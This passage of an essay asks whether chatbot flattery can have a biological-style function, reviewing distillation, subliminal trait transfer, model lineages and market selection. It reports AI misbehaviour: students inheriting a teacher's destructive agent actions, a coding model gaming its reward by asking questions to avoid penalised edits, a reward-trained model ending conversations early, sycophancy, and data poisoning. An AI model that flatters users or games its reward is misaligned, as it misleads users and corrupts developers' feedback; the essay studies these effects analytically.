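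That comparison overstates the copying. Dang and colleagues also trained a control teacher on the same tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. Its students still acted destructively 6.9% of the time, because learning to write short, decisive plans had made them quicker to act in general. When the agents could investigate before acting, students of the destructive teacher acted destructively 24.9% of the time and students of the control teacher 4.9%, so the trait itself accounts for about 20 percentage points. The results also varied widely between training runs. Three runs of the main experiment gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. When a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student, the average rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three runs fell well below the starting rate.

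### The dispute over subliminal learning

Researchers disagree about how training on meaningless data can give a student model its teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity along this direction, and a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a very similar shift. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they reversed the shift in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.

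On this account, a single internal shift makes the model talk about cats and alters the digits that this particular model writes. A student with the same internal layout can best reproduce those digits by adopting the shift, so it also acquires the liking for cats. In a model with a different layout, those digits aren't linked to cats. The account also explains why some preferences don't pass on. Adding the corresponding shift for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs directly to the model didn't affect its stated preferences, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers either.

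Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a setting called its rank. They found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks, though the most effective rank varied by animal, and that it vanished when training could change all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, a student did so in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only about 13% without a system prompt.

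Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with this sort of low-rank training, but they treat that as a clue to the mechanism. Even if the effect is an artifact of the training method, it is still copying in Millikan's sense, because a process that copies only under certain conditions still copies under those conditions. The finding matters more for how often such copying happens outside the laboratory, since a developer may well train all of a student's weights. The imprinting study also trained its students with adapters, so it doesn't remove this doubt.

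*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the central finding, but the effect varied with the model and the type of training data. In the most striking case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and Ministral-8B acquired almost no preferences from either.

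Qwen students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers even named their teacher's animal less often than the control student did. These teachers affected their students without making the students resemble them, so these cases are not reproduction in Millikan's sense.

### Copies of copies

A proper function requires ancestors, so it matters whether a trait can survive being copied more than once. Vo and colleagues ran the owl experiment for ten generations. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that praised owls, had it write 30,000 number sequences, and kept only those containing nothing but digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on these sequences and had it write the numbers for the next generation. Because each later copy started fresh, it could acquire a liking for owls only through its predecessor's numbers.

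The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 questions about animals. Across three lineages, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation after the teacher and to 21.1% by the tenth. The untrained model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. After the first drop, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average. Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would die out or level off.

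Vo and colleagues selected two of the three lineages because a large share of their teachers' outputs passed the filter, so the decay rates describe these lineages and are not an estimate for a typical teacher. Among eight teachers that were equally fond of owls and differed only in their random starting conditions, the share of usable outputs ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher answered the number prompts mostly in words, which left 444 usable sequences, and its students never picked up its liking for owls. The shortage of data seems to have been a large part of the reason. When Vo and colleagues cut a successful teacher's data to 444 sequences, its students mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all the data.

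When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls altogether, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the original teachers. Adding a tenth-generation student's shift to the untrained model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even with no system prompt. The students had retained something that could produce the preference, though they no longer expressed it without the system prompt.

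This makes it less clear what distillation copies. One could test this by having a model that no longer mentions owls write the numbers for the next generation, and Vo and colleagues suggest a similar test as a next step. If the preference reappeared in the model's students, that would mean distillation copies the internal shift, and the talk about owls would be more like the arms in Millikan's example. The preference could then belong only to one of her higher-order families.

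### Could human writing explain the resemblance?

A teacher and its student may both flatter because both learned from people who flatter, so seeing the trait in both doesn't show that the student copied it from the teacher. But this can't explain the imprinting results, because the teachers with opposite traits came from a single model and their students also started out identical. Human writing had contributed the same things to both sides of the comparison, so it can't explain a difference between them.

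There is similar evidence from models made outside such experiments. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a method for identifying a student's teacher from the student's writing alone. It compares recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun and a verb, rather than the words themselves. They tested it on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and on twelve models that other developers had since made from those two. The method traced all fourteen to R1, but it did not trace the two original models to R1 before their distillation. If the resemblance came from human writing, the original models should have resembled R1 too.

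Ten of the twelve later models had received no further answers from R1, so the signature had persisted through other kinds of training. The signature is grammatical, though, so a student model could copy R1's sentence structure without copying its attitude to users.

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, instead compared the sequences of actions that coding agents take. On a measure where zero means identical habits, a student and its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed by 0.25, while models from different generations of one family differed by 0.52 on average. This result comes from only one student-teacher pair, and the comparison left out the student's base model, so the two might have been fairly similar before distillation.

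The objection still applies to some extent to agreeableness, which many models presumably have before distillation. If the student in the earlier example says "You're right" with probability 0.5 and its teacher does too, distillation would leave the student's probability unchanged. A teacher with a different probability would have changed it, so the counterfactual holds, but it would be odd to say that the teacher caused the resemblance, because the two models matched before training. If the teacher's probability is 0.7, the student's rise from 0.5 to 0.7 is copied, and the original 0.5 has another source. Showing that distillation had copied flattery would require measuring the student beforehand and comparing it with students of a less flattering teacher.

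### Copying without selection

Distillation can therefore satisfy the copying condition for a trait that the developer never meant to pass on. These experiments mostly don't meet the other conditions set out earlier. In particular, the traits' effects didn't cause them to be copied, so they fail the test of cause. Tang and Yen gave their teachers opposite attitudes to harm and then trained the same number of students from each, so neither attitude's effects gave it more descendants. The preference for owls likewise passed down ten generations without ever helping a model to get copied.

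In ordinary distillation, the developer wants the teacher's ability and gets the teacher's other traits along with it. Those traits spread only because they accompany the ability, just as the green balls in Sober's toy reach the bottom only because they are small. Spreading this way gives the traits no proper function.

Selection can enter when the developer filters the teacher's answers. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the filter even worked against a preference for owls when it kept appearing where it didn't belong. The team trained two more teachers with larger adapters, and these wrote about owls in most of their number sequences. The filter removed most of their output, and their first students rarely or never mentioned owls.

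The filter in the agent study also removed the behaviour it targeted, discarding between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, but the student still acquired the trait. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself might have conveyed information, because the tasks it left were a distinctive set. They couldn't confirm this, and with larger models the trait was passed on even though the filter kept most of the data. Either way, removing visible examples of a trait does not reliably select against it.

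A filter's effect on flattery depends on what it rewards. One that checks for correct answers would remove flattery only when it led to mistakes. One based on users' ratings could favour flattering answers because they please people, which would be selection for flattery.

In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when such choices recur in every generation. In their model, a company selects some of its model's outputs and trains the next version on them. The public then keeps or shares some of the new version's outputs, which join the pool of data. At each stage, the chance of choosing an output is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so the better-liked output is usually chosen, but not always.

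Selection can maintain a trait that copying alone would let fade. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter, and the company compares answers in pairs, with a reward of 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a plain one. The flattering answer then wins about 73% of mixed pairs. If each new version reproduces the selected answers exactly, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 62%, then to 72% and 82%, and approaches 100%. If copying lost a tenth of the flattery each time, roughly what the later owl generations lost, the rise would stop at about 76%.

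Falahati and colleagues prove that if the company's and the public's favourite outputs overlap, partly or fully, only the shared favourites survive in the long run. If they have none in common, the company's preferences determine which outputs remain, and the public's choices matter only among those. A company that really disliked flattery could keep it out of such a loop even if users loved it. The proofs assume perfect copying and fixed preferences, which real training doesn't offer. The results of an experiment with GPT-2, a small early language model, broadly matched the predictions. When both parties wanted four-word responses, the average length reached four words within ten rounds. When the company wanted shorter responses than the public did, the length first moved towards the company's range and then rose slowly to about four words.

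That experiment both copied response length and selected for it, because the rewards measured length. Distillation could also copy and select for flattery if the people choosing the answers rewarded it.

Selection can also enter through the choice of which model to distil. If a developer distils one model and ignores its competitors, that model gains a student that the others don't have. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes this happening between competing companies. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found developers using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that the borrowing goes in both directions, since prominent American developers now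 build products on open Chinese models. Jang and colleagues mention an openly documented case, OLMo 2, whose developers used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train it.

Leading models therefore do seem to have more students than obscure ones, which is a kind of differential reproduction. But Reuters presents distillation as a way to build capabilities while American restrictions limit China's access to advanced chips. If developers choose a teacher for its skill at coding or reasoning, its flattery is a linked trait, copied along with the skill, and being copied this way doesn't give the students' flattery a function.

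## Are successive versions of a model descendants of one another?

A company usually presents each new version of its chatbot as the successor of the last, but the shared name is little evidence of how the company made it. The company may have distilled the old version's answers into a new model, fine-tuned the old version's weights, trained a fresh model with the old recipe, or trained a fresh model to fit the same written description of how the chatbot should behave. Flattery can persist in all four cases, but the new version has not always copied it from the old one.

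### Copied weights

Fine-tuning is the clearest case of descent. The new version starts as an exact copy of the old one, so at first it flatters just as much. This meets Millikan's standard for reproduction because, if the old version had flattered less, the new one would have started out flattering less, and it would probably have stayed that way unless the further training interfered.

The further training can break the dependence, though. Suppose the developer keeps fine-tuning until the model sides with mistaken users in exactly 10% of test conversations. Old versions that did so in 30% and 15% of conversations would then have equally flattering successors. The new version's level of flattery would not be copied from the old one, even though the developer started with a copy of the old weights.

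Fine-tuned models also inherit what their parents learned, which organisms mostly do not. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, points out that this kind of inheritance, which Lamarck proposed and biology rejected, is trivial with a weight file. This difference from organisms doesn't matter for Millikan's definition, which doesn't depend on how the ancestor got the trait.

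One could object that fine-tuning changes an existing model rather than producing a new one. Biologists have a similar dispute about plants. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2009) starts from the idea that reproduction makes a new individual, and that particular earlier individuals of the same kind are the main cause. But thousands of quaking aspens can grow from one root system, and some biologists count them as a single individual. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued that dandelions grown from asexual seeds are, for evolutionary purposes, scattered parts of one plant. On a view like his, a company that keeps fine-tuning the same weights has one long-lived model rather than a lineage of models.

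Millikan's definition mostly avoids this dispute, because it requires the later thing to depend on the earlier one, but not to be a new individual. The dispute matters more for counting a model's descendants.

### A reused recipe

Suppose the company trains version 5 from scratch with the recipe it used for version 4, and both versions flatter users. Version 5's flattery is not a copy of version 4's, because version 5 would have flattered just as much if an accident of training had made version 4 blunt.

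But the company has copied the recipe, and even a small part of it can bring a trait back. Gilestro cites a finding that about 250 documents can instil a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest train on about twenty times more data than the smallest. If a company left such documents in its dataset, the behaviour could return in every version without any version inheriting it from the last.

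In Millikan's terms, the recipe is then like the genes and the flattery is like the heart. The flattery of versions 4 and 5 can belong to a higher-order family only if some part of the recipe has the proper function of producing flattery. That part could have acquired this function without anyone intending it. Perhaps the company once tried two recipes, and only one rewarded answers that users had rated highly. If that recipe made the chatbot more flattering, and the company reused it because users liked the flattery, then the step that uses ratings is there partly because it produces flattery. If the company reused the recipe because it made the chatbot better at programming, the flattery is only a linked trait, and the step does not have the function of producing it.

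Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a mathematical model of selection on recipes. Each recipe has some amount α of an ingredient, between 0 and 1, and developers reuse recipes in proportion to their success f. The average amount of the ingredient among the reused recipes then differs from the earlier average by

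Cov(f, α) / f̄

which is the Price equation again. The average cannot fall if adding more of the ingredient, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, never makes a model do worse on whatever determines success. Dalla Riva notes that this condition can fail, for example when training improves a proxy for performance and makes the real thing worse.

Dalla Riva tested the idea on tiny language models trained on Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. Here α was the share of the training code that still had its brackets. Each model's score was how much better it predicted valid code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets scored about zero, those with α = 0.1 scored 0.46, and those with α = 1 scored 0.78. Over 25 generations of selection, the average α rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

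In this experiment the recipes passed on only a setting, and each model's sensitivity to brackets came from its own training. But that sensitivity produced the high scores that made the recipes spread. There is therefore a good case that it has a proper function as a member of a higher-order family, although that function would not be unintended, because Dalla Riva chose the test.

The model assumes that a recipe's success doesn't depend on which other recipes are present, and that the standard of success stays roughly fixed. Dalla Riva considers its assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets. Engineers who deliberately fix faults or borrow methods from other companies don't necessarily violate the assumptions, since this may only bring the population to the same target sooner. But if a company began to penalise flattery, the target would change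 and the model's predictions would no longer hold.

### A written specification

A company may instead write down the character it wants and train each new model to fit the description. The company then copies a text, and the source of that text determines whether one version's traits depend on the previous version's. If the company wrote "be warm and encouraging" before it had built anything, a colder version 4 would not have made version 5 colder. If it wrote those words after seeing how much users liked version 4's warmth, a colder version 4 would have led to a different text and a colder version 5.

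This second kind of dependence works through people who read, judge and write, so it is looser than copying a file. But Millikan's theory also covers words and customs, which pass from person to person in much the same way. A bigger difficulty is that a company is unlikely to write instructions for flattery it doesn't want. The flattery could still return as a side effect of the instruction to be encouraging, and that instruction would then work like any other part of a recipe.

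### What is it that descends?

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three types of reproducer. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, copies itself with its own machinery. A collective reproducer, such as a human body, has parts that also reproduce. A scaffolded reproducer relies on machinery outside itself, as a virus relies on the cell it infects. A set of weights is a scaffolded reproducer, because the company's staff and software copy it. Like a virus, it can have descendants even though it depends on something else to reproduce.

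Not every theory of reproduction would include models. The philosopher James Griesemer requires material overlap, meaning that some of the parent's matter becomes part of the offspring. Models don't meet this requirement, because sending a weight file from one computer to another transfers no material. Griesemer (2013) acknowledges in *Scaffolded Development* that Godfrey-Smith challenged the requirement with retroviruses and other examples. *Why did some viruses evolve to be giants while others did not?* makes a related distinction between cells, which keep physical continuity from one generation to the next, and viruses, which need only pass on information. Models resemble viruses in this respect.

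Besides its weights, a chatbot usually has a system prompt, and perhaps filters and tools. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* describes a collective reproducer as so tightly integrated that it reproduces as a whole, as a body does and the inhabitants of a city do not. A chatbot's parts seem closer to the city's inhabitants, because a company can replace the system prompt and keep the weights. If the flattery comes from the system prompt, it descends from earlier prompts.

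The unit of descent might be the weights, the recipe, the dataset or the prompt. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* describes an influential framework from Richard Dawkins and David Hull. It separates replicators, which pass on their structure, from the things they build, whose success decides which replicators spread. A reused recipe fits the role of replicator well. Users deal only with the model it builds, but the model's success leads the company to copy the recipe. When the company fine-tunes a model instead, the weights are both the replicator and the thing users deal with.

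The 2026 simulation study *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* treats fine-tuning from a parent, reusing data and transferring an architecture all as inheritance. That may be reasonable for a simulation, but Millikan's definition requires distinguishing them, because one thing always reproduces another in some particular respect. To trace flattery across versions, one has to identify the copied thing it depends on, which can change from one version to the next. If a company fine-tunes version 2 into version 3 and then trains version 4 from scratch, the flattery's first-order family ends with version 3. A higher-order family can continue only if the same part of the training recipe was producing the flattery all along.

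### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest study of descent among models, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Its family trees come from tags in which developers name the model they started from. One tree, which began with an IBM Granite model, had 147 members over five generations. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

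The traits in this study were entries in a model's public record, such as its licence, its languages and the task it performs. The study compared the words in these records, giving rarer words more weight. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random, but siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were more like each other than like their parent.

Random mutation would not make sibling models more similar to each other than to their parent. If a parent has ten traits and each child changes one at random, each child differs from the parent in one trait and usually from its sibling in two. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same way. Laufer and colleagues found that they do. Parent and child had different licences in about 15% of roughly 320,000 cases, and 84% of those changes followed a single ordering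 of the most common licences, broadly from restrictive to permissive. The listed task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed a single ordering of tasks. Derived models also listed fewer languages and shifted towards English.

Traits produced by directed change can still have functions, since Millikan never requires variation to be random. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) replaces random mutation with a directed search through possible programs and still treats the process as evolution. But directed change makes copying harder to identify. When two siblings share a trait that their parent lacks, they didn't inherit it from the parent, but their developers may have used the same software or wanted the same customers. For example, the documentation of about 30% of derived models contains wording such as "automatically generated", which probably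 comes from software that developers use for fine-tuning. Flattery could appear throughout a family in the same way if everyone who fine-tuned a model used the same popular set of flattering conversations.

The trees also trace only inherited weights, not shared training methods. Laufer and colleagues count two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as unrelated because each is listed as its own base model, although Alibaba may well have trained both in much the same way. The study used only records, so it cannot show whether any behaviour passed from parent to child.

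### Finding a model's parent

Developers' tags can be wrong or missing, so researchers have looked for evidence of descent in the models themselves. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, rely on the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the answers it trained on. A child should inherit this advantage from its parent. For any two models f and m and any task, they calculate

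δ(f → m) = average of [S(m) − S(f)]

where S is the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the correct answer, and the average runs over examples of the task. If f is the parent of m, then δ should be large for the one task on which m had extra training and near zero for every other task. If m is the parent of f, it should be negative for the task on which f had extra training. An algorithm then finds the family tree that best fits all the pairs.

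In tests on 25 small trees, the method picked the right parent 74% of the time when it could use the original training examples. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. The result is evidence of copying in Millikan's sense, at least for this kind of trait, since the child does well on certain examples partly because its parent trained on them. However, the method needs every model in the tree and a list of all the training tasks. A reused recipe could also cause errors, because a fresh model trained on the same tasks would presumably show the same advantages without having inherited them.

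Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test claims of descent by comparing models' weights. They subtract the suspected child's weights from the parent's and build a third model from the difference. If the claim of descent is true, the parent's knowledge should equal the knowledge the child has kept plus the knowledge the third model shows it has lost. The method worked reliably on image classifiers, image generators and language models. The researchers designed it to detect stolen models that the thief has altered and to reject false claims that a model's grandparent is its parent.

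Both methods show that one model came from another, but not that it inherited a particular trait. To test this for flattery, one would have to take two parents that differ in flattery, fine-tune both in exactly the same way, and compare the children, much as the imprinting study compared students of opposite teachers.

### Models with several parents

Developers also combine the weights of several models into one merged model. Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their family comparisons, and Ogawa and colleagues excluded them altogether, because a tree allows each model only one parent. Millikan's definition can cover merged models, since a merged model's flattery can depend on each parent's.

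The strength of that dependence varies with the method. The simplest method is to average the parents' weights, and Gilestro notes that this shrinks a change found in only one of N parents to 1/N of its size. Gilestro compares this to Fleeming Jenkin's objection to Darwin that if offspring were blends of their parents, each cross would halve a rare advantage until it disappeared, and selection could never establish it. Flattery found in only one of three merged models would probably weaken too, though not necessarily to a third, because a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights.

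Another method, routing, keeps every parent intact and sends each question to the one trained for it. On a set of hard tasks, routing among specialist models scored 0.50, compared with 0.41 for averaging them. But a routed system is less clearly a new individual. It resembles a lichen, a partnership of fungi and algae that sometimes reproduces as a whole and sometimes releases spores of the fungus alone.

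Frequent merging can also destroy the skills a lineage has built up. Gilestro followed three lineages of language models for six generations, with each lineage learning one new skill per generation. When the lineages had to merge with one another every generation, their average accuracy eventually fell from 0.65 to 0.27, while lineages that never merged reached about 0.80. In the main experiment, no lineage left more descendants than another, so there was descent without selection, and nothing the models inherited could have gained a proper function from the process.

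Companies also borrow from one another without merging anything. If one company copies a training step that made a rival's chatbot popular, and the step makes its own chatbot flatter users, that flattery may descend from flattery in the rival's chatbot. This is because Millikan's families are defined by copying, regardless of who owns the models.

### How many generations are enough?

Millikan's definition of a proper function doesn't set a minimum number of generations, so a trait of a commercial chatbot might have one even if the chatbot has had only five or six versions. The definition requires the trait and its effect to have been correlated among actual competitors, and in principle a single round of selection might be enough. For example, a company could test twenty candidates, find that users preferred the flattering ones because they flattered, and fine-tune one of those into the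 next version. The number of competitors matters as well as the number of generations, because a correlation among only two models would mean very little.

It is also unclear what counts as a generation. Laufer and colleagues count each reported fine-tuning step, while *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) counts each cycle of improving a model or agent. A company may go through many such steps between two public releases, so version numbers could make a lineage look shorter than it is.

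A short release history is a more serious problem for the evidence. Suppose flattery has no influence on a company's choices, and at each release the company is equally likely to choose the more flattering or the blunter of two candidates. It would still have a 1 in 16 chance of choosing the more flattering one four times in a row, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so ten times in a row. Four increasingly flattering releases are therefore weak evidence that the company chose them for their flattery.

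The history that gives a trait its function may also begin before the product existed. Ulrich Krohs has objected that Millikan's theory cannot give functions to new traits that have not yet been selected. Roloff answers this kind of objection with derived functions, which a new trait gets from whatever produced it. If developers have long trained on user ratings because doing so made earlier chatbots more pleasing, that practice may have the function of producing traits that please users. Flattery could then have a derived function even in a product's first version. Millikan adds that a thing can have a derived function but be unable to perform it, because the device that made it was working under abnormal conditions. If a first version's training went wrong, it might flatter too clumsily to please anyone, but its flattery could still have the function of pleasing users.

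## How could success in a market select among model traits?

A popular chatbot earns its developer more money, but the next chatbot doesn't automatically inherit its traits. Users can select for a trait such as flattery only if their reactions influence which traits later models have. This can happen when a developer trains a model on users' ratings, tests candidates on users before choosing one to release, keeps investing in the products that earn the most, or copies a successful competitor.

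| Channel | What varies | What the developer copies or keeps | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings as a training reward | Replies | The tendency to give well-rated replies | Hours or days |
| Tests on users | Candidate models, or changes to the recipe | The winner, and data from its conversations | A week for the test, a month or more between releases |
| Revenue and usage | Product lines | The line's weights, recipe and budget | Probably months or years |
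| Imitation by competitors | Different companies' models | Weights, outputs or ideas | Days for public weights, longer for anything that needs training |

### Ratings as a training reward

Users of Meta's AI assistant can react to a reply with a heart, but do so for only about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model (a model that scores replies) to predict which replies would get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each prompt, and training reinforced the one with the best score. The training run, which took one or two days, also used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

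The team trained three versions that differed only in how much the hearts counted in training, and randomly assigned users to them. Compared with the version trained without hearts, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version where they counted moderately and 28% more to the version where they counted heavily.

In this channel, replies compete for high scores from a reward model, which stands in for users' direct choices. A kind of reply can therefore spread because it scores well, even if users don't much like it.

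The loop can also be faster. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, takes about five hours to collect users' responses, adjust the weights of its Composer model, test it and release it again, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Each release starts from the previous release's weights, so copying passes on habits that training has strengthened.

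One of these habits, asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, was unwelcome. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, so a bad edit could lower its score but a question could not. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor changed the reward. The questions had become more common because they avoided a penalty, an effect that no developer wanted and that did not depend on users liking the questions.

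### Tests that decide which model ships

A developer can also compare finished models by how much people use them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each of the last eight, Meta typically ran a week-long test in which 10% of traffic went to the new model and another 10% to the current one. It then compared how many people chatted with each model and how much they chatted. Seven of the eight new models did better than the model they were tested against. Meta deployed roughly one new model a month between August 2024 and April 2025.

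It is less obvious what a winner passes on, because training starts from the Llama 3.1 model, not from the previous winner. The previous version influences the next largely through its conversations with users, which supply training material. This can be enough to pass on some habits. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the model was imitating emojis from earlier in the conversations. If the earlier replies had contained fewer emojis, the model would have had fewer to imitate, so this looks like reproduction in Millikan's sense.

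The competitors can also be smaller than a whole model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one update. Before release, it compares the update with the current model on a small number of users. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year.

### Revenue and imitation

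Selection by revenue is probably slower, because a company needs a long run of results before it drops one product line and expands another. Revenue is also a poor guide to what users think of any particular trait, since a line can earn more by being cheaper or by coming installed on people's phones. If the company keeps the winning line running without building new models from it, the line's traits could have functions on that basis only under Garson's theory.

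A competitor can copy a successful model's weights if they are public, train on its outputs, or imitate whatever users seem to like about it. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company built both Composer 2 and its successor on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Copied weights initially carry over all of the model's traits, including those that had nothing to do with why it was chosen. A company that imitates only a rival's friendly tone copies far less, but it is more likely to have chosen that trait for its effect on users.

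### Are more running copies a new generation?

A successful chatbot is also literally copied more, because serving more users requires more machines running the same weights. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

Each running copy is a reproduction in Millikan's sense. So if users switch to a chatbot from its rivals because it flatters them, and the company therefore loads it onto more machines, the flattery of the extra copies would seem to have the function of pleasing users.

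However, if every running copy of a model counted as offspring, long-windedness would make a model more successful simply by wasting computing time. A model that writes answers twice as long needs roughly twice as much computing time to serve the same people, so the company has to run more copies of it. It would be odd to conclude that long-windedness has the function of keeping machines busy.

Extra copies don't start a new generation either. They are identical, so selection has no differences to act on, and the next version doesn't descend from any one copy. If the company switched off half of them, it would have fewer conversations to train on, but it could still build the same successor. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* avoids this difficulty by defining an AI's fitness as the computing resources that people allocate to its descendants.

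A change in the number of running copies can still change which traits people encounter. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on one of three language models and instructed to act either selfishly or for the common good. The assistants played games in groups, using strategies the models had written in advance. Users then tended to copy the model and instruction of users whose assistants had earned more. In groups of 64, 81% to 91% of users ended up with selfish assistants, depending on the game. Nobody trained a new model, so only the users' choices spread. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the difficulty of switching, which would probably slow such a shift in a real market.

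Running copies therefore count as reproductions, but their numbers can explain why the next version flatters only if the developer builds that version from the popular one or from something it left behind, such as its conversations.

### Working the Price equation

The short form of the Price equation assumes that variants pass a trait on unchanged. The full equation also allows for imperfect copying:

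Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Let z be 1 for an agreeable variant and 0 for any other, so that its average, z̄, is the agreeable share of the population. Let w be the number of copies a variant leaves, and w̄ its average. Δz is the average difference in z between a variant and its copies, and E is the average over all variants. The covariance term measures selection, and the Δz term measures what copying adds or loses.

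Imagine 100 variants, of which 40 are agreeable and leave 1.5 copies each, while the other 60 leave 1.0 each. The next generation contains 60 agreeable models and 60 others, so the agreeable share rises from 40% to 50%. To get this from the equation, note that the average number of copies is 1.2. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the separate averages:

0.6 − (1.2 × 0.4) = 0.12

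Dividing by 1.2 gives 0.10, which is the rise of 10 percentage points.

If a tenth of the agreeable variants' copies lose the trait, 6 of the 60 are no longer agreeable. That leaves 54 out of 120, so the share reaches only 45%. In the equation, Δz is −0.1 for agreeable variants and 0 for the rest, and the copying part is

(0.4 × 1.5 × −0.1) / 1.2 = −0.05

which cancels half of the gain from selection. With the same numbers in every generation, the agreeable share would keep rising but level off at 70%. If more than a third of the copies lost the trait, agreeableness would decline even though agreeable variants left more copies.

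### Traits that come along

If the 40 agreeable variants also give long answers and the other 60 give short ones, long answers have the same covariance with success as agreeableness does. With perfect copying, they also rise from 40% to 50%. These figures would be the same whether users cared about agreeableness, length or both, so we can't use the equation to identify a function here, just as we can't in training.

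The effects of the two traits can be separated only if the link is looser, so that some variants have one trait without the other. Suppose 30 of the 40 agreeable variants and 10 of the 60 others give long answers, and only agreeableness affects success. Long answers still become more common, appearing in 55 of the 120 copies, or about 46%. But agreeable variants leave 1.5 copies each whether their answers are long or short, so length doesn't affect their success.

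Developers can arrange such comparisons deliberately. Han and colleagues made sure their reward model had little preference for long or short replies, and the version with the heaviest weight on hearts wrote replies only 2% shorter than the version trained without them. Length therefore can't explain much of the difference in hearts. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more positive tone, but both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said "bye" more often. The word appeared in 0.72% of replies from the version trained without hearts, 2.0% with a moderate weight on hearts and 2.8% with a heavy weight.

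People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Users were probably not rewarding the goodbye itself, but the reward model learned to score goodbyes highly, and the most heavily trained version of the AI model sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking. A reward model can in this way turn a trait that was only linked in users' reactions into one that training selects for, because the trait now raises the score.

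Nie and colleagues found a similar problem with length. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the answer that followed, so a reward model trained on thumbs-ups scored wordy replies higher than questions.

Tests between whole models link even more traits, because all of the winning model's traits succeed together. Meta's tenth version could add pictures to a conversation without being asked, which Nie and colleagues say was the main reason people used it more. Any change in its tone would have succeeded along with the pictures. When Cursor tested its training method on Composer 1.5, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages, but waiting time also fell by 10.3%, so the faster responses may explain some of the improvement.

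### A simulated market

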